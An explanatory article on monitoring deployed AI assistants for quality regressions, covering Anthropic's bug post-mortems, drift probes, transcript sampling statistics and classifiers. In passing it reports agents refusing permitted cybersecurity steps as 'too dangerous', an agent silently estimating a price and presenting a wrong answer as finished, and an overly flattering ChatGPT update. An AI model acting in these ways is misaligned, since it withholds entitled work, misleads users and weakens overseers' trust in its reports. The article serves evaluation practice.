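The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, the ability to read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got far more bad replies than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud.

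The corrupted output was easier to recognise because a single transcript was enough to show that something was wrong. A wrong setting gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English reply might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic's models had already been dropping tokens in 2024 because of a mismatch in number formats. The models calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that had to identify the same token as most likely could then get different results, and that token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for the setting where they had noticed the problem, in which the model always picks the most likely token. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch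 and removed the workaround.

The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

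Anthropic's usual checks had missed all three bugs. The company ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Its engineers also tried out changes by hand, and it released new versions to a small "canary" group first. But the benchmark results were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid part of the damage.

User reports contained evidence of the bugs, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. Early reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Later ones seemed to contradict each other because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes and didn't immediately see the connection.

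Privacy controls slowed the search further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine some of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

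Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests and was simply relying more on evaluations. A unit test that compared the approximate method with an exact calculation might have caught the dropped tokens, if it had used one of the affected batch sizes. It wouldn't have caught the routing error, which arose between components.

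### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes them to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, so tests that sent prompts straight to a model would not have detected the problems.

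| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's checks had found |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared after a pause | 26 March – 10 April | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or internal use |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 – 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

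Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default. After further complaints, the company reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

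Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. After an hour without a message, the prompt cache no longer holds the session, and the server has to process the whole history again. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point to shorten the history and so save time and money. A bug made the software delete it again at every later message, keeping only the latest block. The model continued to work, but increasingly without access to the reasons for its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

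This bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

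The bug caused cache misses because each deletion changed the start of the text, so the server couldn't reuse its cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A sudden rise in cache misses could have led engineers to the bug, although it would have looked like a cost problem.

The system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added these limits because Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to be wordy. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

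Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people used the /feedback command or posted reproducible examples online. Many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, which had made the problems harder for them to find.

Some users also did their own analysis. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had moved from reading several files before an edit to editing more directly. An agent may have good reason to edit early in any one session, so the change shows up only across many sessions.

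InfoQ considers these findings a close match for Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that the shift Laurenzo described ran from late February into early March, so it began before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had started hiding the full reasoning from users. Hiding it could explain an apparent fall in reasoning, but not a change in the order of reading and editing, which is visible in the tool calls. Another possible cause is a feature from early February that let the model decide how much to reason.

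### Repeating test prompts on the live system

A team can look for such changes by sending the same prompts to the live system at regular intervals. Chauvin and colleagues use about the shortest prompt possible, the letter "x". They request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to them. Because these fluctuate, the researchers average them over 24 hourly requests and compare the averages with those from the previous 24:

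S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests that something in the model or its servers has changed.

In a laboratory test on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915. Testing with 100 algebra questions gave 0.878, a difference that could be due to chance. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing with the letter "x" would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

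The researchers then monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised more than 200 alarms a day, so they reported a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

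The method can't distinguish an improvement from a decline, and only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares one reply from the live service with several from a trusted copy of the model and ranks the live reply among them. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. A dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model, which is a reason to make them resemble ordinary requests.

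A team needs many prompts with known solutions to tell whether answers have become worse. The tracker MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. With 50 results, the success rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points for the change to be significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 results, a week's worth, and to 2.3 points with 1,400. Anthropic's length limits were in place for four days, or about 200 tasks at that rate, so a 3% loss would have been indistinguishable from noise.

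The test prompts also have to pass through the whole product and reproduce the way people use it. A single question would never have triggered the bug that deleted old reasoning, so the shop's test set would need some long conversations, including a few that resume after an hour's pause.

### From 2% to 3%

Live test prompts cover only the situations somebody thought of. A team can measure the effect of a change on real customers by running the old and new versions side by side and assigning customers to them at random. Comparing this week with last week is less reliable because the mix of questions changes; for example, far more customers ask about returns after Christmas.

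Suppose the old version fails in 2% of conversations and the new one in 3%. In 100 conversations with each, the shop would expect two failures and three, which is no basis for a decision. In 1,000 with each, it would expect 20 and 30, but the difference would typically vary by about 7 through chance alone. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

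where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

The shop therefore has to judge about 7,600 conversations, which would take a reviewer more than 250 hours at two minutes each. A classifier is faster, but its errors make the difference between versions harder to detect. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, the measured rates will be about 2.6% and 3.4%, and the shop will need about 7,300 conversations per version, or 14,600 in total. The shop also has to choose the right measure of failure. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update that users had liked in a side-by-side test.

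A gradual release exposes fewer users to a faulty version, but it also slows data collection. If the shop gives the new version 1% of its traffic, it will collect about 140 conversations a day and take almost four weeks to reach 3,800. At 10%, it will take less than three days. A small canary group can reveal a crash within minutes, but judging quality takes longer. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which it observes the change before releasing it more widely. Waiting also allows time for rare conditions to occur, such as a session left idle for an hour.

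Even a large comparison can miss a fault that affects few requests. The 2025 routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A fault of that size couldn't raise the shop's failure rate from 2% to 3% even if every affected conversation failed. If it raised the failure rate in those conversations from 2% to 12%, the overall rate would be 2.08%, and detecting the increase would take about 490,000 conversations per version. Comparing the faulty servers with the others would take roughly 100 conversations from each group. The shop, or the company that runs its model, can make that comparison only if the log records which server, software version and system prompt produced each reply.

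OpenAI's Codex team took this approach in October 2025, after complaints that its overall metrics didn't explain. It changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that processed it, and tested each type of hardware separately. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the team removed them. The team also found a bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo reports no single large cause for the complaints and attributes them to small faults and changes in how people used Codex.

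Users complained about Codex again in May 2026, this time about GPT-5.5. On 15 May the team said that it had found nothing conclusive and that its systems were healthy. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, said such reports sometimes come from users who have grown used to a model and want more. The next morning, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex announced that the team had found and fixed two issues that could explain the decline.

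## Reading a sample of transcripts

Somebody has to decide which replies are failures before a 2% failure rate can be compared with a 3% one, and people who haven't read any conversations may not know what to look for. The shop's staff might check every quoted return window without noticing that the assistant cites a Repair Charter. Reading transcripts from start to finish can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has identified. If the sample is random, it also shows roughly how common each kind is.

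### From notes to failure types

Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* sets out the usual procedure. The two consultants, whose course has had more than 5,000 students, present their advice as strong opinions from practice, not as experimental results.

Someone who knows the product reads each conversation, including the retrieved documents and tool calls, and writes a free-form note on anything that served the customer badly. For the shop, the notes might include "says 60 days, policy is 30" and "gives a repair time that no page mentions". One mistake often causes others, so beginners can note just the first failure in each transcript. Readers also record problems that the model didn't cause, such as a missing tracking link, and look for causes later.

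The reader then groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. A language model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, which hides two different faults. In the shop, a model might file both of the notes above as "wrong information", although the fix for one is to delete a page and the fix for the other is to tell the assistant not to guess.

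The reader continues until new transcripts stop adding or changing types of failure, which qualitative researchers call *theoretical saturation*. Husain and Shankar recommend a pool of about 100 varied transcripts for each cycle. A person should read at least 30 of them unaided, because early suggestions from software can bias what the reader notices. A coding agent can then search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. A cycle typically takes two to four weeks. Between cycles, the team reads 10 to 20 transcripts a week, mostly unusual ones, and it starts a new cycle after a major change or a surge of complaints.

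Husain and Shankar advise against writing detailed criteria before reading the transcripts, because people discover some of their standards only when they see a case that breaks them. They call this *criteria drift*. For example, a support agent may pass refund requests to a human exactly as the policy requires, and a reader may realise only after several conversations how much this frustrates customers. Standards can also loosen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who asked an agent for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that it had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough.

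If a reader's criteria drift partway through the sample, the counts will be inconsistent unless the reader rechecks the earlier transcripts. For example, if the shop's reader decides at the fortieth transcript that failing to ask about a fault counts as a misread request, they need to check the first 39 again for that failure.

Reading transcripts can also show that the obvious explanation for a bad result is wrong. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity exercises. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. From the scores alone, this had looked like a lack of skill.

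### How far 300 transcripts go

Suppose the shop draws 300 of the week's 100,000 conversations at random, and a reader finds six in which the assistant wrongly says 60 days. The estimated prevalence is 6/300, or 2%, but another draw might easily have contained three or ten. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, works well for small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

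where p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 300, it gives a range from 0.9% to 4.3%, or between 900 and 4,300 customers a week. Reading 1,200 conversations and finding 24 failures would narrow the range to between 1.3% and 3.0%.

A rare failure may not appear in the sample at all. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, a randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p. All n conversations in a sample are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

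1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would affect 100 of the shop's customers every week. The chance of seeing it in a sample of 300 conversations is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. To raise that chance to 95%, the shop would have to read n conversations, where 0.999ⁿ = 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. The table assumes that reading each conversation takes three minutes.

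| Conversations read | Reading time | Chance of seeing a 2% failure | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 hours | 45% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 99.8% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 150 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of a failure that never appears in the sample. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, so finding none puts the upper bound near 1%. For a sample of n transcripts, the bound is about 3/n. The shop could find no failures in a sample of 300 and still have almost 1,000 a week.

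Saturation is therefore a weak stopping rule. A type of failure that occurs in 2% of conversations still has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 random transcripts. The estimate that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays gives a better idea of how much the reader has missed. If a random sample contains 12 failures, and four of them are the only examples of their type, then roughly 4/12, or a third, of all failures in the shop's traffic belong to types the reader hasn't seen.

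Reading all 100,000 conversations would remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but it would take 5,000 hours, a week's work for 125 people. Agents' transcripts take much longer to read than a short chat. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents for research, with runs that last from minutes to more than 19 hours. Most reported spending at least an hour making sense of a run. At an hour each, a sample of 300 runs would take 300 hours to read.

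### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all traffic. However, reviewers spend most of their time reading conversations with nothing wrong.

A *stratified* sample divides the traffic into groups and draws a set number from each. In the shop, about 12,000 conversations a week mention a return. A team interested in the return window could read 150 of these and 150 of the others:

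| Group | Conversations in the week | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a return | 12,000 | 150 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 88,000 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The raw share, 25 out of 300, is 8.3%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many conversations about returns. To recover the overall rate, the team weights each group's rate by the group's share of the traffic:

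0.12 × 25/150 + 0.88 × 0/150 = 2%.

Put another way, each conversation read from the first group stands for 80 others like it, and each from the second for about 587.

In the same 15 hours, the reader finds 25 examples of the failure instead of six. If the failure occurs only in conversations that mention a return, the estimate is also more precise, with a range from 1.4% to 2.8%. But finding none in 150 of the other conversations is consistent with a rate of up to 2% across all the others, which would mean about 1,700 more failures. Stratifying makes the estimate more precise only if the team has a good idea of where the failure occurs.

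Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling groups that are rare but important. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, a random sample of 100 would contain only about five of them. They also suggest covering transcripts of different lengths, and reading just the beginning and end of some to get through more. A reader who does this would miss a customer's request for a French plug in the middle of a long conversation.

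A *targeted* sample contains conversations with a suspicious signal, such as a repeated request, an unusually long exchange or a complaint. For agents, Dubois and colleagues also look for runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. Targeting is the practical way to collect examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. A targeted sample can't give the overall failure rate on its own, because conversations without the signal had no chance of being selected and reweighting the sample can't correct for that.

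Every signal also picks up some kinds of failure more than others. Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that negative feedback misses problems users don't report, and that a classifier favours problems it can already detect. They advise including some randomly chosen transcripts in every batch.

The same caution applies to their pool of 100. They suggest having an agent sort transcripts into clusters of similar content and pick a varied selection. This is a good way to find many types of failure quickly, but a count from such a pool doesn't measure prevalence because small clusters are overrepresented. A team that wants to rank failures by frequency needs a random sample or known sampling weights.

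### What readers miss

The interval from 0.9% to 4.3% accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If the reader misses half of them, then a sample of 300 transcripts in which six failures were found actually contains about twelve, or 4%.

People overlook many silent failures. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology company to give tasks to a web-browsing agent and check its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent hadn't found the youth price and had estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed. The participants were running several tasks at once, so a reviewer with nothing else to do might have caught more.

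In a second experiment, twelve people used three kinds of summary to judge finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, they gave a correct verdict 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reader using that standard would also accept the kettle conversation, because the assistant searched the policy, looked up the delivery date and added the days correctly.

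*From Review to Reuse* (2026) gives further evidence that people need something to compare the answer with. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs of office tasks, such as screening job applications or sorting customer reviews, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They were right in one of the ten sessions where they looked only at the finished output, and in 17 of the 23 where they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request. Participants chose how to review, so the difference may be partly because careful people compare more. One person who missed an error said it was like getting a bank statement, where you assume the summary is right without checking each entry.

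Some failures are visible only to a reader with the right knowledge. Husain and Shankar advise against giving this work to an outside firm, whose staff may not know the product or its users. The company AnkiHub hired fourth-year medical students to judge answers about medicine. For the shop, a reader may only need to know what changed on 1 March. Husain and Shankar also recommend showing the reader the result of a conversation, such as a confirmation or a database entry, next to the transcript. A reader who could see the payment record there could catch the toaster refund that never went out.

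Tiredness probably makes all this worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first two studies used one-hour sessions, which are too short to show how attention changes over 15 hours of reading. The shop can at least shuffle the transcripts, so that a tired reader isn't left with all the refund conversations at the end of the day.

### Disagreement and faulty answer keys

Two readers of the same transcripts may reach different verdicts. Suppose two people read the same 300 conversations and each flags eight as failures, but only four of these are the same. They agree on 97.3% of the conversations, made up of those four and the 288 that neither flagged. This percentage overstates how well they agree on what counts as a failure, because two people who each flagged eight at random would agree on 94.8% on average.

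*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader flags a conversation. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here κ = (0.973 − 0.948) / (1 − 0.948), or about 0.49. The low value reflects the fact that the readers agreed on only four of the twelve conversations that at least one of them flagged.

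Husain and Shankar recommend that readers label transcripts separately, discuss the cases where they differ, add a rule or example that would settle each one, and relabel the transcripts it affects. If the readers still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar prefer that a single expert judge everything. This saves time and keeps the standard consistent, but it hides uncertainty about the labels. If one of the readers above had worked alone, the shop would have counted eight failures without knowing that half of them were open to dispute.

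Dubois and colleagues make the number of readers depend on what the readers are judging. One careful reader is enough for a factual matter, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judging tone or harmfulness takes several. Ideally the readers don't know what result the researcher expects or what label a classifier has already given.

Readers who rely on a faulty answer key can also agree with one another and be wrong. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that "96.12" had been marked wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections the score was 95%, though part of the gain came from running the model in less restrictive software.

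As models improve, more disagreements between a model and a person may turn out to be the person's mistake. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong and then found that the errors were in the human solutions. A reader could make the same mistake with the shop's policy, though it is much simpler than physics. If the reader's notes give only "30 days" but orders placed before 1 March keep the old terms, some of the replies that say "60 days" are right. When the reader's verdict conflicts with the assistant's reply, the verdict is worth checking as well as the reply.

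### Software that helps people read

Transcripts of agents' work can be too long for anyone to read in full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine a single run in which an agent and its 79 helpers generated almost 13 million tokens while trying to write a research paper. Reading that much text at an ordinary speed would take a person more than 600 hours.

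Several tools shorten the search. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces Docent, which lets users ask an AI agent why runs fail, search transcripts by meaning, group the results and record human judgements. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to build, runs searches and LLM judges over thousands of transcripts and lets users check the results against human labels. Transect builds on Inspect Scout. It divides a run into phases on a timeline and links each label to the messages it describes.

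In the 13-million-token run, Transect's timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A reader looking at a few messages at a time could miss this pattern. But this was a demonstration on one run and did not compare Transect with unaided reading. Pilditch and colleagues warn that LLM judges produce more text to check, and that judges that agree with one another may still be wrong.

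Only a few studies have compared people with and without such help. Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers review two long runs, one in an ordinary chat workspace and one in Atlas, which shows the agent's decisions as a branching tree. The researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas and found the work less demanding, but these self-reports don't show whether they found more mistakes. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which had 12 participants, a new interface that listed requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface that the agent was right.

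*From Review to Reuse* found that participants gave the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with an ordinary chat view and in 15 of 23 (65%) when they could also see the run as a graph of connected steps. But every run contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that the graph helped people find failures, but it doesn't show whether the graph helped them tell failures from successes.

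The type of error probably explains much of why a graph of steps helped here when the flowchart did worst in the other study. In one task, the request wrongly swapped two groups of articles, and the graph showed each group going to the wrong place. Correct verdicts rose from one in six to five in six. In another task, the agent took a fictional place in a job application for a real European location. The graph showed nothing unusual, and correct verdicts rose only from two in six to three in six. A graph of the steps would help the shop notice that an agent never called the refund tool, but it would do little to expose a reply based on an outdated page.

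The clearest gains from AI assistance come from reviewing court files rather than transcripts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers who check whether a claim meets a fixed list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, they were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. Reading transcripts for known failures is similar work, because the reader has a specific question and can check the cited passage. A reader looking for failures that nobody has named has no such question, and the assistant's choice of passages may draw attention away from those failures.

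### Reading compared with other methods

Anthropic's guide sets reading beside five other ways of judging an agent:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Fast, repeatable, no risk to users | False confidence if the tests don't resemble real use |
| Monitoring the live system | Shows real behaviour at scale | Problems reach users first, and there are no correct answers to grade against |
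| Side-by-side tests of two versions | Measure the effect on users | Take days or weeks and say little about causes |
| User feedback | Brings up unexpected problems, with real examples | Sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems |
| Reading transcripts | Catches subtle problems and teaches the team what good work looks like | Slow, with uneven coverage and tired or inconsistent readers |
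| Structured studies with trained raters | The most reliable human judgements | Expensive, hard to repeat often, and raters disagree |

These are engineers' assessments, and the guide has no figures for how many failures each method finds. People reading the assistant's output, rather than transcripts, caught most of the silent failures in Wu's log.

Anthropic adds that reading usually gives a qualitative impression instead of a clear measurement. That is true if people read whatever catches their eye. If they read a random sample and agree on definitions first, they can estimate a failure rate with a margin of error, though their own mistakes can still affect the estimate.

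The guide recommends reading a sample every week and reserving trained raters for subjective questions and for checking LLM judges. The shop could read 75 random conversations a week in just under four hours, or 300 in four weeks. That is enough to estimate how often a steady failure occurs, such as the wrong return window. But if a fault lasted four days, like the length limits in Claude Code, the reader would see only about 43 conversations from that period. If the fault spoiled one reply in 50, the reader would have a 58% chance of seeing it at least once.

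## Classifiers that scan the logs

A classifier can label all 100,000 of a week's conversations overnight, so it can catch rare or short-lived faults that a person reading a random sample of 75 would miss. But most classifiers detect only faults that someone has specified, and all of them make mistakes.

### Four kinds

| Kind | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or format rule | Text or fields of the log | Match or no match | Perhaps an hour to write, almost nothing to run |
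| Small trained model | The words of a conversation, after training on labelled examples | A score from 0 to 1 | Days of labelling, then about a millisecond per conversation |
| LLM judge | The transcript, a definition of the failure and any facts needed to check it | Pass or fail, with a reason | 100 to 200 labelled examples, then at least one model call per conversation |
| Clustering | Many conversations, without labels | Groups of similar conversations | A few dollars of computing, then hours of a person's time to interpret the groups |

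A rule that compares two parts of the log is often more useful than one that looks for a phrase. The shop could flag any reply that cites a document missing from its catalogue, which would catch the Repair Charter. It could also flag any reply that announces a refund when no refund call succeeded. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise trying such checks first. If code can test a condition directly, a few passing and failing examples are enough to confirm that the check works.

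Somebody still has to think of each rule. Sharma, Barke and Zorn's *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's own prompts and instructions and checks transcripts against them. It could extract an instruction to look up the order before quoting a deadline. But if the instructions still gave the return window as 60 days, it would have no basis for flagging the kettle reply.

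A small trained model learns from labelled conversations which words accompany a failure. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. The team flags conversations that score above a threshold it chooses, and a lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Advani's word-counting detector, which beat LLM judges at finding false success, belongs to this group. It takes a millisecond per conversation, so it would scan the shop's week in under two minutes.

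An LLM judge can follow a definition in ordinary language, so it can recognise "two months" as the outdated return window without a list of synonyms. Husain and Shankar recommend building a separate judge for each type of failure, giving it only the parts of the transcript it needs, and asking for a pass or a fail. They advise against scores from 1 to 5 because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4.

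Software that builds judges automatically doesn't always follow this advice. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes trying an Anthropic plugin on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The plugin built one evaluator with four checks on how the assistant transferred phone calls, so a failure could have come from any of the four. Three of the checks needed only code.

Judges may also do better if they review a long transcript step by step. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* reports a test on about 50 failed agent runs with around 700 steps. Written critiques of each step gave the best agreement among people and between people and judges. When judges labelled a whole run at once, they missed failures. Atla sells evaluation software. Every run in the test had failed, so the result provides little evidence about false alarms.

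Clustering doesn't need a definition of failure. Software converts each conversation, or a summary of it, into an embedding and groups those that lie close together. A guide from OpenAI demonstrates this on invented orders for electric cars. It turns each agent run into a compact document, looks for behaviour that recurs across runs, then examines one important pattern to find where a person should look. Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026) automate a similar search in *Insights Generator*, arguing that every agent in live use fails in ways its developers did not expect.

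Embeddings usually capture the subject of a conversation, so the conversations are usually grouped by subject. The shop would probably get one group for returns, containing both correct and incorrect replies, and a person would have to notice that some give 30 days and others 60. Clustering is better at revealing an unexpected subject, such as hundreds of customers asking about a Repair Charter. Some companies also use it to study conversations without letting staff read them.

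Other monitors analyse a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic runs some of these in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).

### From 6,500 flags to a 2% failure rate

Suppose the shop scans its 100,000 weekly conversations for the outdated return window, which the assistant quotes in 2,000 of them. The classifier has a recall of 80%, so it finds 1,600. It has a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of the other 98,000 conversations, or 4,900. Of the 6,500 total flags, 1,600 are correct, so the classifier's precision is about 25%.

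Good conversations outnumber failures by 49 to 1, which is why a small false-alarm rate does so much damage. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 29%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | All flags | Precision | Time to read the flags (3 minutes each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | 6,500 | 25% | 325 hours |
| 1% | 980 | 2,580 | 62% | 129 hours |
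| 0.1% | 98 | 1,698 | 94% | 85 hours |

If the shop reported the share of flagged conversations as its failure rate, it would claim 6.5% instead of 2%. Husain and Shankar recommend correcting for the classifier's known errors. The flags come from failures the classifier catches and good conversations it wrongly flags, so

f = r × p + a × (1 − p),

where f is the flag rate, r the recall, a the false-alarm rate and p the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

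p = (f − a) / (r − a).

For the shop, this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%.

The result is only as accurate as the two error rates used to calculate it. Suppose the shop believes that recall is 80% but it is really 60%. The classifier then catches 1,200 failures and raises 6,100 flags in total, and the formula gives a failure rate of about 1.5%. The shop would undercount its failures by about 500.

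A mistake about false alarms is worse. If the shop puts the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 5%, the formula gives 3.3%, and if it uses 6%, the formula gives 0.7%. At 7%, the answer is negative. Such mistakes are easy to make because a small test set gives only a rough false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags five of 100 good test conversations, the 95% range for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide for estimating a 2% failure rate. To know the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the shop would have to label about 7,300 good conversations. With that much labeling, it could estimate the failure rate directly, without the formula.

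The labelling may still be worthwhile if the shop can use the same error rates for months. A classifier with steady error rates is also good at detecting changes, even when nobody knows the exact rates. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the weekly flags rise from 6,500 to 7,250, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 80. A rise that large is a good reason to start reading the logs, but it doesn't prove that the assistant got worse. A seasonal rise in questions about returns would also increase the count, by giving the classifier more correct replies to misjudge.

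### Combining the classifier with a human sample

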